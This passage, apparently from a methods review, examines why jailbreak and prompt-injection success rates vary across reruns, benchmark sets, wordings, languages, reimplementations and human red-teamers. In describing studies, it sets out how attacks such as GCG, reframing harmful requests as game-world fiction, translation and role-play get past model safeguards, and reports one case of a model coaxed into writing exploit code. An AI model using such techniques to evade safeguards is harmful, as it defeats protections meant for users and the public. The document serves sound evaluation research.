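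Real goals differ in difficulty, which makes the list steadier. In a neighbouring field, *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether AI agents could trigger 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system. The agents succeeded on 56 in the first run and 52 in the second, with 45 successes in common. The result changed for 18 cases, whereas about 50 would have changed if every case had had the same 54% chance of success. Most of the cases were evidently easy or out of reach, and the results for the rest depended on chance. When the agents retried the 37 cases that had failed twice, they succeeded on one more in the next run and none after that.

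The two lists still matter to whoever has to fix the failures, because a red team that stopped after its first run would report an accurate rate but miss seven failures that the second run found. For predicting harm at scale, the rate is what matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticises earlier work for describing unstable refusals without estimating how many incidents they would cause. At one failure per 1,000 requests, a service would fail about 1,000 times in a million such requests.

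### Why adaptive attacks diverge

An adaptive attacker uses each response to choose the next move. If the target refuses bluntly in one run and explains its refusal in another, the attacker will write different follow-ups, and the two conversations soon have little in common. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) notes that when one model repeatedly revises its attacks on another, a new seed sends the search along a different path to a different "best attack". With a fixed list of prompts, a chance result on one prompt does not affect the next.

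In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) searched for prompt injections against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, using a program that kept an archive of promising situations and returned to them to explore further. They ran two versions of the program with five seeds each. The number of findings ranged from 0 to 16, with an average of 1.8 for one version and 4.6 for the other. If findings occurred independently, the standard deviation for the version that averaged 4.6 would be about 2, but it was 6.0, probably because an early discovery leads the program to several related ones. The findings were automatic alerts, and 70 to 90% of alerts across the experiments were false, so the spread reflects both the search and its detector.

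One of the five seeds produced 16 findings with the second version of the program, and the other four together produced seven. Bhatt and colleagues used only the first of these seeds in several other experiments. In one of them, a new scoring rule appeared to cut the findings by 94%, from 16 to one. The other four seeds averaged about two findings each without the new rule, so the drop may be mostly luck.

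Other adaptive attacks have given steadier results. *AMT-X* (2026) ran a multi-turn attack three times with identical settings, and it fully succeeded in 28, 29 and 33 of 42 cases. That spread of 12 percentage points is about what chance alone would produce with 42 independent cases. The results may be steadier than those of the search by Bhatt and colleagues because each conversation starts afresh, so chance differences between cases average out. In a search with one archive, chance results in one case affect later ones, and the team has to repeat the whole search to see how much it varies.

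Results also vary more between reruns when a test has few tasks. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated six experiments three times each and found standard deviations from 0 to 11.5 points, with an average of 7.1. The published rates are consistent with experiments of only six or ten tasks, where a single task changes the rate by 17 or 10 points. One attack can still consistently outperform another despite variation between runs. *Divide and Inject* (2026) repeated two adaptive attacks with three seeds on four models, using 81 tasks. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 5.8 points, and the same attack had the higher average on all four models.

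An attack tool can produce identical results on every run if the target's responses are fixed. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) ran a security scanner against artificial targets with fixed responses, ten times in each of four scenarios. The counts within each scenario were identical, even though the scanner made some random choices. According to the paper, the counts will probably vary when the targets are real language models.

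### Changing counts on unchanged code

Customers have already noticed the problem. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a review of automated testing tools, report that two customers independently scanned unchanged code again and got different numbers of findings. The model version hadn't changed either, and Noumi and colleagues blame ordinary sampling. They support the explanation with a formula. If a run involves L random decisions, and no decision has more than a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, then:

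Probability that two runs are identical ≤ κ^L

With κ = 0.99, two runs would match on all of 100 decisions at most 37% of the time. With 500 decisions, they would match on all of them less than 1% of the time.

The formula assumes that κ is an upper limit on the chance that the runs match at each decision, given that they have matched so far. It also assumes that L counts only decisions with uncertain outcomes. Including even one decision with a certain outcome would raise κ to 1, and the formula would then rule nothing out. The two runs also need separate random draws, so they can't share a seed.

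With κ = 0.98 and 100 decisions, the formula gives a limit of 13%. Halving the number of decisions raises it to 36%, and halving the chance that each decision changes, so that κ = 0.99, raises it to 37%. The formula therefore doesn't support Noumi and colleagues' conclusion that removing decisions helps far more than lowering the temperature. Which helps more depends on how many decisions a team can remove and how far it can lower the temperature.

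More importantly, the formula concerns identical paths, but the customers complained about findings, and very different paths can lead to the same finding. In Erdem's *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models each attacked the same deliberately insecure server 100 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 48 distinct strategies and still fully succeeded in 85 runs, while GPT-4o-mini used 98 and fully succeeded in 56. Noumi and colleagues accept that identical paths can't be expected and suggest comparing findings instead, by dividing the number found in both runs by the number found in either. For the Linux vulnerabilities, that gives 45 ÷ 63, or 71%.

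### When the provider changes the model

The model version in the customers' scans was the same, but the system behind it may have changed. Noumi and colleagues had this problem with their own tool when a provider changed a safety filter and the model that wrote the test attacks began to refuse work it had done the week before. A rerun would have found fewer failures in the target simply because the attacking model refused more requests.

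Providers acknowledge that their hosted systems change. OpenAI supplies a *system fingerprint*, a code that changes when the company updates the configuration that serves a model. OpenAI says these updates may happen a few times a year. In ChatGPT, a router chooses which model answers, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company continuously trains the router on users' behaviour. The card also compares GPT-5 with the latest versions of older models and warns that the older models' scores may differ from those published at launch. Anthropic says its cybersecurity filters for Fable 5 may change in response to feedback.

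Users can't always see such changes. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had decided to make a set of Fable 5 safeguards visible. The safeguards restricted work on developing advanced language models. While they were hidden, a tester could have mistaken their effect for the model's own behaviour.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company patched a model against a known attack. Anthropic released the model on June 9. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access for all users. Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique and restored access on July 1. It says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but doesn't say how often the technique worked before.

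Anyone who repeats Amazon's prompts today is testing the new filter. A failed attempt is evidence that the patch works, but it doesn't contradict what Amazon found in June. It also doesn't show that the filter would stop a new variant, since the 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. A success could mislead too, because Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests here as well, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A judge who read only the response might record a successful attack on Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 had written the response.

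To measure the effect of a patch, a team must run the same attack the same number of times on the old and new systems. Outsiders can rarely do this because providers usually replace the old filter or retire the old version. The public had only three days to test Fable 5 with its original safeguards. A team can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of an open model, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same model can perform differently on different companies' servers.

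### What to repeat and record

A team should repeat the part of the attack where chance affects the result. For a fixed list of prompts, that means sampling several responses to each prompt. Larsen's figures for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that a team needs one response at temperature zero, three at 0.3 and at least five at higher temperatures to match the majority verdict more than 97% of the time, although finding rare failures takes many more. For an adaptive search, it means restarting the whole search with new seeds. Bhatt and colleagues saw their averages settle after three or four seeds, but they checked only one ordering of five seeds, so other teams shouldn't treat that as a rule.

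The record should include the date, the exact model version, any system fingerprint and the settings the provider actually applied. Erdem meant to run all four models at a temperature of 0.3, but the code never sent that setting to Anthropic, so Claude Sonnet 4 ran at the default of 1.0. Erdem discovered this only by checking the code afterwards.

Noumi and colleagues also recommend running a short set of standard tests at the start of every campaign to catch changes in the provider's filters. Requests that the model has always refused or always fulfilled are the most useful for this, because chance is unlikely to explain a different result.

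Full transcripts let a team correct mistakes later. An early draft of Erdem's paper reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had refused to continue in many of its runs. The complete logs showed that the supposed refusals were 91 error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers, which had cut short 39 of the 100 runs. The other 61 had all succeeded.

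## Choosing the harmful requests to test

The goals in a test stand for a larger population of harmful requests. There is no full list of that population to sample from, so researchers write the requests themselves, often using companies' usage policies as a guide. Their list therefore reflects which requests they thought of and how they phrased them, and a second team with its own list can get a different ASR from the same attack on the same model.

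### The sets in common use

Before 2025, researchers relied heavily on two public sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG. The paper describes 500 harmful instructions on themes such as cybercrime, misinformation and discrimination, but the released set has 520.

*HarmBench* covers a broader range of requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and then wrote by hand 510 requests for things that would break laws or widely held norms. Of the 400 text-only requests, 200 are short and self-contained, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 come with background text, such as a profile of the person the attacker wants to deceive. The background text makes these requests hard to satisfy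 with a search engine. The other 110 requests include an image.

Many AdvBench requests are nearly the same. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) used a language model to score the similarity of every pair of requests, with scores near 1 for almost identical pairs. More than 45% of AdvBench requests scored 0.95 or higher with at least one other request. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of maths problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of its requests duplicated at that threshold. For their own experiments, Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-duplicates, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520.

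Duplicates give some requests more weight in the ASR. Suppose a list of 100 goals contains 40 versions of one request that the model always refuses, plus 60 distinct requests, half of which succeed. The ASR is 30%. If the team keeps only one of the 40 versions, the ASR rises to 30 out of 61, or 49%.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page now labels the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates models well. That label is based on responses from 81 models to the 400 text requests without any jailbreak, so a strong attack might still separate the models.

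One newer set is *FORTRESS* (2025), by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues. It has 1,010 prompts, 500 of them public, in ten subcategories that follow national laws and international conventions. Experts wrote the prompts to get past a model's safeguards, so each one combines a goal with an attack. Each also has a harmless counterpart, which helps identify models that refuse too much. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes a safety index launched on December 1. The index combines a version of FORTRESS with three other public evaluations and one of the company's own. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which makes the requests easier to defend as harmful, and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

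### Subsets that nobody can rebuild

*Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that many papers use just part of one. It cites evaluations with only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. Researchers use subsets to save compute, focus on harder cases or drop poor prompts, but they often explain their selection badly or not at all.

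The name of a request set doesn't identify which of its requests a team tested. Stanford AIMS Lab's HarmBench results cover 400 requests, while Golchin and Wetter used only the 200 short ones. Beyer and colleagues used the 300 that don't involve copyright in one experiment and the first 100 in two others. All of them say which requests they used, so another team can use the same ones.

A paper that reports only "50 prompts from AdvBench" doesn't tell another team which 50 to use. If two teams each draw 50 of the 520 prompts at random, they have about five in common on average. Selection that isn't random can cause larger differences. An attack that succeeds on 60% of the easier half of a set and 10% of the harder half has an ASR of 35% on the whole set, but a team could report anything from 10% to 60% depending on its mix of the two halves. When a reimplementation gets a much lower rate than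 the original, neither team can tell whether the second team built the attack wrongly or tested it on harder prompts.

Not recording which requests were used can also inflate a later result. The AdvBench paper optimised one attack string on 25 requests and then tested it on 100 others. A team that didn't know which 25 those were might include them in its own test of the string.

Beyer and colleagues argue that testing on small subsets increases the field's total computation. With default settings, GCG runs the model about 256,000 times for each goal. The first team saves computation by testing only 50 goals, but anyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun the competing attacks on the same 50. Beyer and colleagues recommend using full datasets where possible and otherwise selecting subsets by consistent rules.

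### "Harmful" requests that are harmless

A complete, public list can still contain the wrong requests. The jailbreak comparison by Chu and colleagues used ten requests for each of 16 categories in companies' usage policies. Without a jailbreak, the requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in categories such as adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the requests to find out why these rates were so high. Some of the adult content requests asked for tips on using dating apps or an explanation of how subscription sites work, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

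They also compared the ten requests on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force during the study. It prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven requests were borderline, and two were harmless. Many of the requests asked whether the model *could* do something, such as help to build an AI system for lobbying, and a model can answer yes and outline the steps without doing any lobbying.

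Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often on political requests, at a rate of over 80%, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call this misleading. A rerun with the same ten requests would probably give a high rate again, because the models would still be answering questions they had little reason to refuse. A team that wrote ten clear violations might get a much lower rate because its requests were different.

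Deciding which requests are harmful takes judgement, and another reviewer might classify some of the seven borderline cases differently. Beyer and colleagues find the same problem in AdvBench, which includes questions about drugs that are illegal in only some places. They suggest limiting jailbreak datasets to content that most, if not all, developers consider harmful.

### How the mix changes a ranking

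Even when every request is valid, the proportions matter. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that safety scores differed significantly between types of harm as well as between models. An overall ASR is therefore a weighted average. With two categories, where w is the share of goals in the easy one:

Overall ASR = w × ASR on easy goals + (1 − w) × ASR on hard goals

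In this invented example, an attack achieves 60% of easy goals and 5% of hard goals against Model A, and 40% and 15% against Model B. These four rates stay fixed while the mix of easy and hard goals changes.

| Mix of 100 goals | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy, 20 hard | 49% | 35% | B |
| 50 easy, 50 hard | 32.5% | 27.5% | B |
| 20 easy, 80 hard | 16% | 20% | A |

The order of the two models changes when a third of the requests are easy. Two teams could agree on all four rates and still publish opposite rankings because one wrote more easy requests. If one model had the lower rate in both categories, no mix could reverse the order, as long as both models were tested on the same requests. If a team publishes its rates by category, others can recalculate the overall rate for a different mix.

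The right mix of requests depends on the threat model. A company worried about everyday misuse might weight categories by how often users ask for each, while one worried about weapons might test only requests about weapons. Using equal numbers per category, as in the set by Chu and colleagues, is convenient but rarely matches either concern.

### The same goals in different words

Golchin and Wetter tested how much results depend on the wording of the requests. They argue that public sets are full of phrases that real attackers would avoid, such as openly saying that they want to commit a crime without getting caught. They had GPT-5.1 replace such phrases with neutral ones and move real people and institutions into settings such as a game world, while keeping the harmful purpose and details. Across ten models, the average ASR rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on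 HarmBench.

The rewording also changed how the models ranked. With HarmBench's original wording, GPT-4o tied for the lowest attack success rate of the ten models, at 0.5% of requests, and Grok 4 had the highest, at 36%. After one round of rewording, GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 89%, and Grok 4's was 80%.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that the original sets overestimate safety because models react to alarming words. But moving a request into a game world is also a jailbreak technique, and they later use it as one, so the increase reflects both more realistic wording and a stronger attack. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the responses. As the judge, it had instructions to check that each response served the original harmful purpose and would be practical in the real world, which limits the risk of counting harmless fiction as a success.

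The apparent effect of wording depends on how often the plain request already succeeds. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared plain and persuasive versions of harmful requests in Indian languages. Persuasion raised the attack success rate by an average of 39.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 31.6 for Gemma3-4B, but only 11.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, which already complied with many of the plain requests.

### The same goals in another language

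Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, had native speakers translate 363 attack scenarios from English into Mexican Spanish and tested four models in both languages. Nine native speakers per language rated the responses, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a success. These are the rates for the text-only versions:

| Model | English | Mexican Spanish |
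|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, but Qwen Omni was in Spanish. The two panels of raters may have had different standards, but a more lenient Spanish panel would tend to lower every model's rate, and Qwen Omni's rose. Ford and colleagues found that role-play attacks in particular became much less effective in Spanish. A test set with more role-play attacks would therefore show a larger gap between the languages.

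Less common languages can produce larger reversals in which model looks safer. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translated requests succeeded against Olmo-32B 3.0% of the time in Chinese and 25.8% in Albanian. The rates for Llama-70B were 5.0% and 4.0%, so Olmo looks slightly safer than Llama in Chinese but far less safe in Albanian.

A team that repeats a multilingual test also needs to know what the first team translated besides the requests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) studied models that can retrieve documents. For four closed models, the share of requests that led to harmful output rose from 17.7% in English to between 28.2% and 55.3% in other languages. In a separate test in four languages, translating the system prompt and tool descriptions along with the requests raised the share of harmful requests the models accepted by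 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points.

A low rate in another language can also come from poor translation or a model's weak command of the language. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) used Google Translate and got fewer harmful responses in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English, but also more gibberish and unrelated text. Misunderstanding can also raise the measured rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examined 50 responses from the model Vicuna to a translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Some judges count such a response as a success because it contains no refusal.

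### Public and private sets

Public datasets let every team test the same harmful requests, but developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Beyer and colleagues show that a model trained to resist the prompts in a dataset looks more robust when tested on that dataset or a similar one. To prevent this, HarmBench forbids developers from tuning attacks or defences on its 410 test requests or on requests with the same meaning, and provides 100 others for development. The rules depend on developers complying, and a company could still collect the test requests by accident along with other text from the web.

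Gray Swan keeps the requests in its 17 benchmarks private so they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them for duplicates, harmless requests or an odd mix of categories. Chouldechova and colleagues could review the ten political requests only because Chu and colleagues had published them.

A claim can also depend mostly on private data. Guan and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than existing models. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that the public datasets were too small to establish that o1 refused fewer harmless requests. They still consider the overall finding sound because OpenAI's larger internal datasets support it, but other teams can't rerun the tests on those datasets.

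Using public and private prompts together is a reasonable compromise, and Scale AI does this when it ranks models on FORTRESS. If a model does far better on the public prompts, its developer may have trained on them, but the private prompts could also be harder. Beyer and colleagues propose releasing new test sets regularly, perhaps every quarter. Each set would be new to the models at first, and outsiders could then inspect it.

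### When a small set is enough

Beyer and colleagues also give reasons to use small sets. Strong attacks take substantial resources, and a requirement to test hundreds of requests would exclude many university groups. A small sample can show that an attack works if the effect is large. They cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model can reach very high success rates. If an attack succeeds on 48 of 50 requests and the model refuses all 50 when asked plainly, chance can't explain the difference, and testing another 450 would add little to the proof of concept.

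Fifty goals are far less useful for ranking two attacks that achieve 25 and 30 of them, because chance could easily produce that gap. A high success rate on 50 similar requests also doesn't show that the attack works on other kinds of harm.

Beyer and colleagues note that 100 carefully selected questions can closely predict a model's score on MMLU, a test of general capability with more than 15,000 questions. This supports using a small subset that someone has chosen and checked for that purpose, but not any 50 prompts a team picks. They suggest that every new dataset include a small, fixed subset for quick experiments and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. They also warn that reviewers may come to accept subset results as sufficient, which would remove the incentive to run the full test.

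## Rebuilding a published attack from its paper

Two groups can build different versions of the same attack even when they use the same goals and target. A paper usually explains the main idea, but the software also depends on many small choices, and a second group has to guess any that the paper leaves out.

### Finding code that runs

The original code would settle most of those choices, but it isn't always available. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched for the official code behind papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination from the two years after ChatGPT's release. They found it for 87% of the 31 papers that introduced a benchmark, but only 44% of 382 other papers. When they tried to run the benchmarks, only 39% worked without changes.

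Published code can also stop working when software it depends on changes. Some benchmarks use OpenAI's library without specifying a version, and version 1.0 of that library broke programs written for earlier versions. Each user then has to fix the code, and different fixes could produce different results, although the study doesn't measure the size of this effect.

### Details that change the success rate

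Beyer and colleagues tested how much small choices matter for GCG, an attack that optimises a string added to the harmful request. They ran it for 250 steps against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench requests, changing one detail of their reference version at a time. They counted the attack on a request as successful if the string from any step worked.

| Version of the attack | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
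| Reference: Meta's chat template and system prompt, strict token filter, 16-bit numbers | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Token filter from the official GCG code | 78% |
| Filter that also allows characters outside the basic English set | 73% |
| 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Beyer and colleagues describe all six as "genuine best-effort implementations a researcher may attempt". With 100 goals, a drop of 30 points is too large to be chance, though differences of a few points could be. The paper doesn't explain why the attack did so much worse without a system prompt. Another group that left out the system prompt, perhaps because the original paper never mentioned one, might wrongly conclude that the published rate was exaggerated.

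The chat template is the text that marks where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's response begin and end. Models are sensitive to where these markers appear, so the same request can have a different effect in another template. Some templates also insert the current date, according to *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a testing toolbox. Identical code can then send different text on different days.

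The numerical precision of a target model's parameters matters because it changes the model being attacked. Storing the parameters as 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers halves the memory they need but represents them less exactly.

The token filter removes token sequences that no user could produce in practice. GCG searches among tokens, but a chatbot's users can only type text, which the system then splits into tokens, and some sequences can't result from this process. Existing filters check only the added string, so they miss cases where its edge merges with the neighbouring text. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. Across 3,000 GCG runs, this removed only 2% more sequences but affected 94% of the runs. The effect on the success rate may still be small, since the rates in the table are 78% and 77%.

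A larger error came from a missing blank token. Llama 2 begins each response with this token, but the standard software doesn't add it automatically. GCG targets a particular opening to the response, and without the blank token that target is one the model is very unlikely to produce. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, Beyer and colleagues achieved 91% of goals with the token and 63% without it. The faulty version runs without an error message, and the blank disappears when the software displays the text, so the attack just looks weaker than it is.

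The code that collects the model's responses can introduce errors too. Researchers save time by processing several requests at once, but standard software handles requests of unequal length badly. On Llama 3.1 8B, 19% of the responses produced this way with standard software matched those from processing each request alone, compared with 71% for the corrected version in *AdversariaLLM*. Rounding errors are too small to explain the difference.

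A team rebuilding an attack also needs to know how long the original search ran and what made it stop. The BEAST attack originally stopped after one minute, so it could get further on a faster chip. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) replaced this rule with one that allowed more computation, to compare BEAST with four other attacks.

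Two careful tests of GCG produced very different success rates on Llama 3.1 8B. Boreiko and colleagues report 10%, while Beyer and colleagues got between 71% and 85% with a system prompt. Boreiko and colleagues used a safety-focused system prompt written for Llama 2. Beyer and colleagues used Meta's standard setup and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any of 250 steps. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much each difference contributed to the gap.

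### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 jailbreaks from 26 papers. The agents could read both the paper and the official code for 22 of the jailbreaks, but only the paper for the other eight.

One agent reads the paper, including its appendices, and writes a detailed specification. Another turns the specification into code, and a third checks that code line by line without running it. The coding agent corrects the code until the checker finds no deviations or the allowed rounds run out. The process took 28 minutes per attack on average. The researchers then tested each attack under *matched settings*, using the original paper's goals, target, attack parameters and judge as far as they could recreate them.

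On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. The individual results varied much more:

| Rebuilt rate compared with published rate | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| More than 10 points lower | 2 |
| 5 to 10 points lower | 5 |
| Within 5 points | 18 |
| 5 to 10 points higher | 1 |
| More than 10 points higher | 4 |

The gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points. Their average size was 5.9 points, or 5.7 using the gaps printed in the paper, three of which don't match its own rates. The mean is close to zero when direction is counted, because 14 attacks did better than published and 14 did worse. A team that rebuilt only the attack that rose from 68% to 88%, or only the one that fell from 72% to 56%, would reasonably report that it had not reproduced the published rate.

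The procedure also raised the mean. If an attack fell more than 10 points short, another agent looked for the cause and tried to repair it. Six attacks went through this process, and their average shortfall dropped from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the repairs, the mean gap for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points. The system kept a repaired version only if it did at least as well as the old one, so chance differences between the two tests could raise the average but not lower it. The system made no equivalent correction to the four attacks that outperformed the originals by more than 10 points, although they were also poor copies.

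Human researchers often work the same way, debugging a rebuilt attack until it reaches the published rate. A match reached through debugging is weaker evidence than a match on the first try. Before the repairs, 20 of the 30 attacks were within 10 points of the published rate, and afterwards 24 were.

High published rates also make agreement easier. Half of the attacks had published rates above 90%, so an overly strong version or an overly lenient judge could overshoot by only a few points. The researchers replaced human judges with GPT-4o for three attacks and matched only one target per paper.

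They also considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, another public set of harmful requests, and left out attacks that need access to a model's internals, such as GCG. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the token errors that Beyer and colleagues found. Most of the included attacks consist of prompt templates and a fairly simple procedure, which are easier to recover from a paper.

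Within those limits, the result is good evidence that a second group can usually get close to a published rate if it keeps the original conditions. The correlation between the published and rebuilt rates is about 0.85, so it is unlikely that the published rates generally depended on details that outsiders can't recover.

### What the official code adds

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks with and without the official code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it. Two complicated attacks accounted for most of the difference. The code raised their success rates by 48.6 and 34.8 points, and raised the other three by between 5 and 10. It supplied default settings and exact formats that the papers had left unclear.

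A version with a higher success rate can be further from the published result. The published average for these five attacks was 77.0%, roughly midway between the averages for the two versions. For four of the five, the version built from text alone came closer to the published rate, partly because the researchers had chosen some of these attacks for their large gains over the published rate when the agents had the code. Among all 30 attacks, the eight built from text alone fell short of the published rates by an average of 4.5 points, and the 22 built with code exceeded them by an average of 2.0 points.

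The result also depends on which model writes the specification from the paper. When Fang and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Kimi K2.5 for this step, the success rate of one complicated attack fell from 100% to 46%. Removing the specification reduced it only to 94%, so for this attack Kimi's specification was worse than none. A simpler attack was hardly affected, scoring 82% instead of 79%.

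Even a faithful copy of an attack can miss the published rate. The researchers compared four rebuilt attacks with their official code by hand and found the core method intact in all of them, yet one scored 13.5 points above its published rate and another 9.5 points below. The higher-scoring copy used a fixed temperature, whereas the original chose a new one for each call to the model. The researchers suspect that the other copy scored lower because of how the software runs the attack and communicates with the model.

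### The same attacks under one set of conditions

Using the same settings as the original paper tests whether a second group can reproduce its published number, but the rates for different attacks still come from different goals, models and judges. To compare the attacks, Fang and colleagues ran all of them on the same goals and targets with the same judge, a setup called a *common harness*.

The researchers ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The average success rate was 79% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30% on GPT-5.1 and 9% on GPT-OSS-120B. On GPT-4o it was 74.5%, about ten points below the average under matched settings, where GPT-4o had been the target in 19 of the 30 tests.

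The averages conceal large changes in how the attacks compare. The original tests of the five attacks below used GPT-4 or GPT-4o:

| Attack | Published | Rebuilt, matched settings | GPT-5.1, common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR (puts the request in a structured format) | 95% | 100% | 78% |
| TAP (revises the request after each response) | 94% | 86% | 0% |
| AIM (disguises the wording) | 94% | 88% | 0% |
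| JAIL-CON-CIT (disguises the wording, several tries) | 92% | 91% | 94% |
| JAIL-CON-CVT (a variant of the same attack) | 79% | 78% | 90% |

JAIL-CON-CVT has the lowest published rate of the five but the second-highest rate on GPT-5.1. TAP and AIM came within 8 points of their published rates under matched settings, so faulty reimplementation probably doesn't explain their failure on GPT-5.1. The order changes again on GPT-OSS-120B, where JAIL-CON-CIT never succeeded but Mousetrap, whose published rate is 87%, reached 82%. These cases show that a published ranking can fail on a new model, but not how often it does, because Fang and colleagues don't report how closely the published order of all 30 attacks matches their order under the common harness.

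Rankings of broad types of attack are also unreliable. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their requests using the target's responses averaged 71.5%, and those that try many independent variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with averages of 26.8% and 50.9%. But the second type contains only five attacks, and the reversal depends on two of them, the JAIL-CON variants. Without those two, its average on GPT-5.1 would be about 23.5%.

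Attack budgets also differ within this harness, because Fang and colleagues gave each attack the budget from its own paper to reproduce it faithfully. Some of the most successful attacks used far more tokens per request than others.

Boreiko and colleagues measured computation when they compared five attacks on ten open models with the same system prompt. The success rates were lower than earlier papers had reported. PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the request, averaged 13% across the ten models. Its published success rate on GPT-4 is 62%, and the version that Fang and colleagues rebuilt scored 64% on the same model.

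In that comparison, the attack that combines a prompt template with random search had the highest success rate on all ten models, ranging from 46% to 98%. GCG came second on six models, AutoDAN on three and BEAST on one. The top attack led by at least 27 percentage points on every model, while the gap between second and third place was sometimes a single point.

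## Choosing and instructing the attackers

Two teams with the same goals, target and judge can still get different success rates because one has better attackers. This is true of human attackers, who invent their attacks as they go, and of automated attackers, which vary in strength and follow instructions that somebody has to write.

### How success is spread among people

Public competitions let hundreds of people attack the same systems under the same rules, so they show how much people's performance varies. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan awarded cash prizes to 161 people, but this only roughly indicates how many did well because some prizes were reserved for particular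 feats, such as a newcomer's first success.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct measure from a successor competition. It analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The top 50 participants, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% of both the attempts and the successes.

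If the same 50 people led in both attempts and successes, they averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes, while everyone else averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes. Both groups would then have succeeded on about 3% of their attempts. Dziemian and colleagues interpret the concentration as a sign that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, but based on these figures, the leaders may simply have tried more often.

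Skill is easier to see in the attacks that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in several scenarios. In four of these groups, a single person had contributed every attack. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that one participant, the competition might have produced much weaker evidence that attacks carry over from one setting to another.

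Many other participants achieve little or nothing. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,674 users of Crucible, a public platform with 30 challenges in attacking language models, and found that 41% never solved one. The median user made 18 attempts, while one user made 37,698, more than a sixth of all attempts. In Gray Swan's late-2026 figures, 1,179 of 4,508 red teamers (26%) broke a model at least once. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest with more than 200 players in which about a third solved everything and many solved very little.

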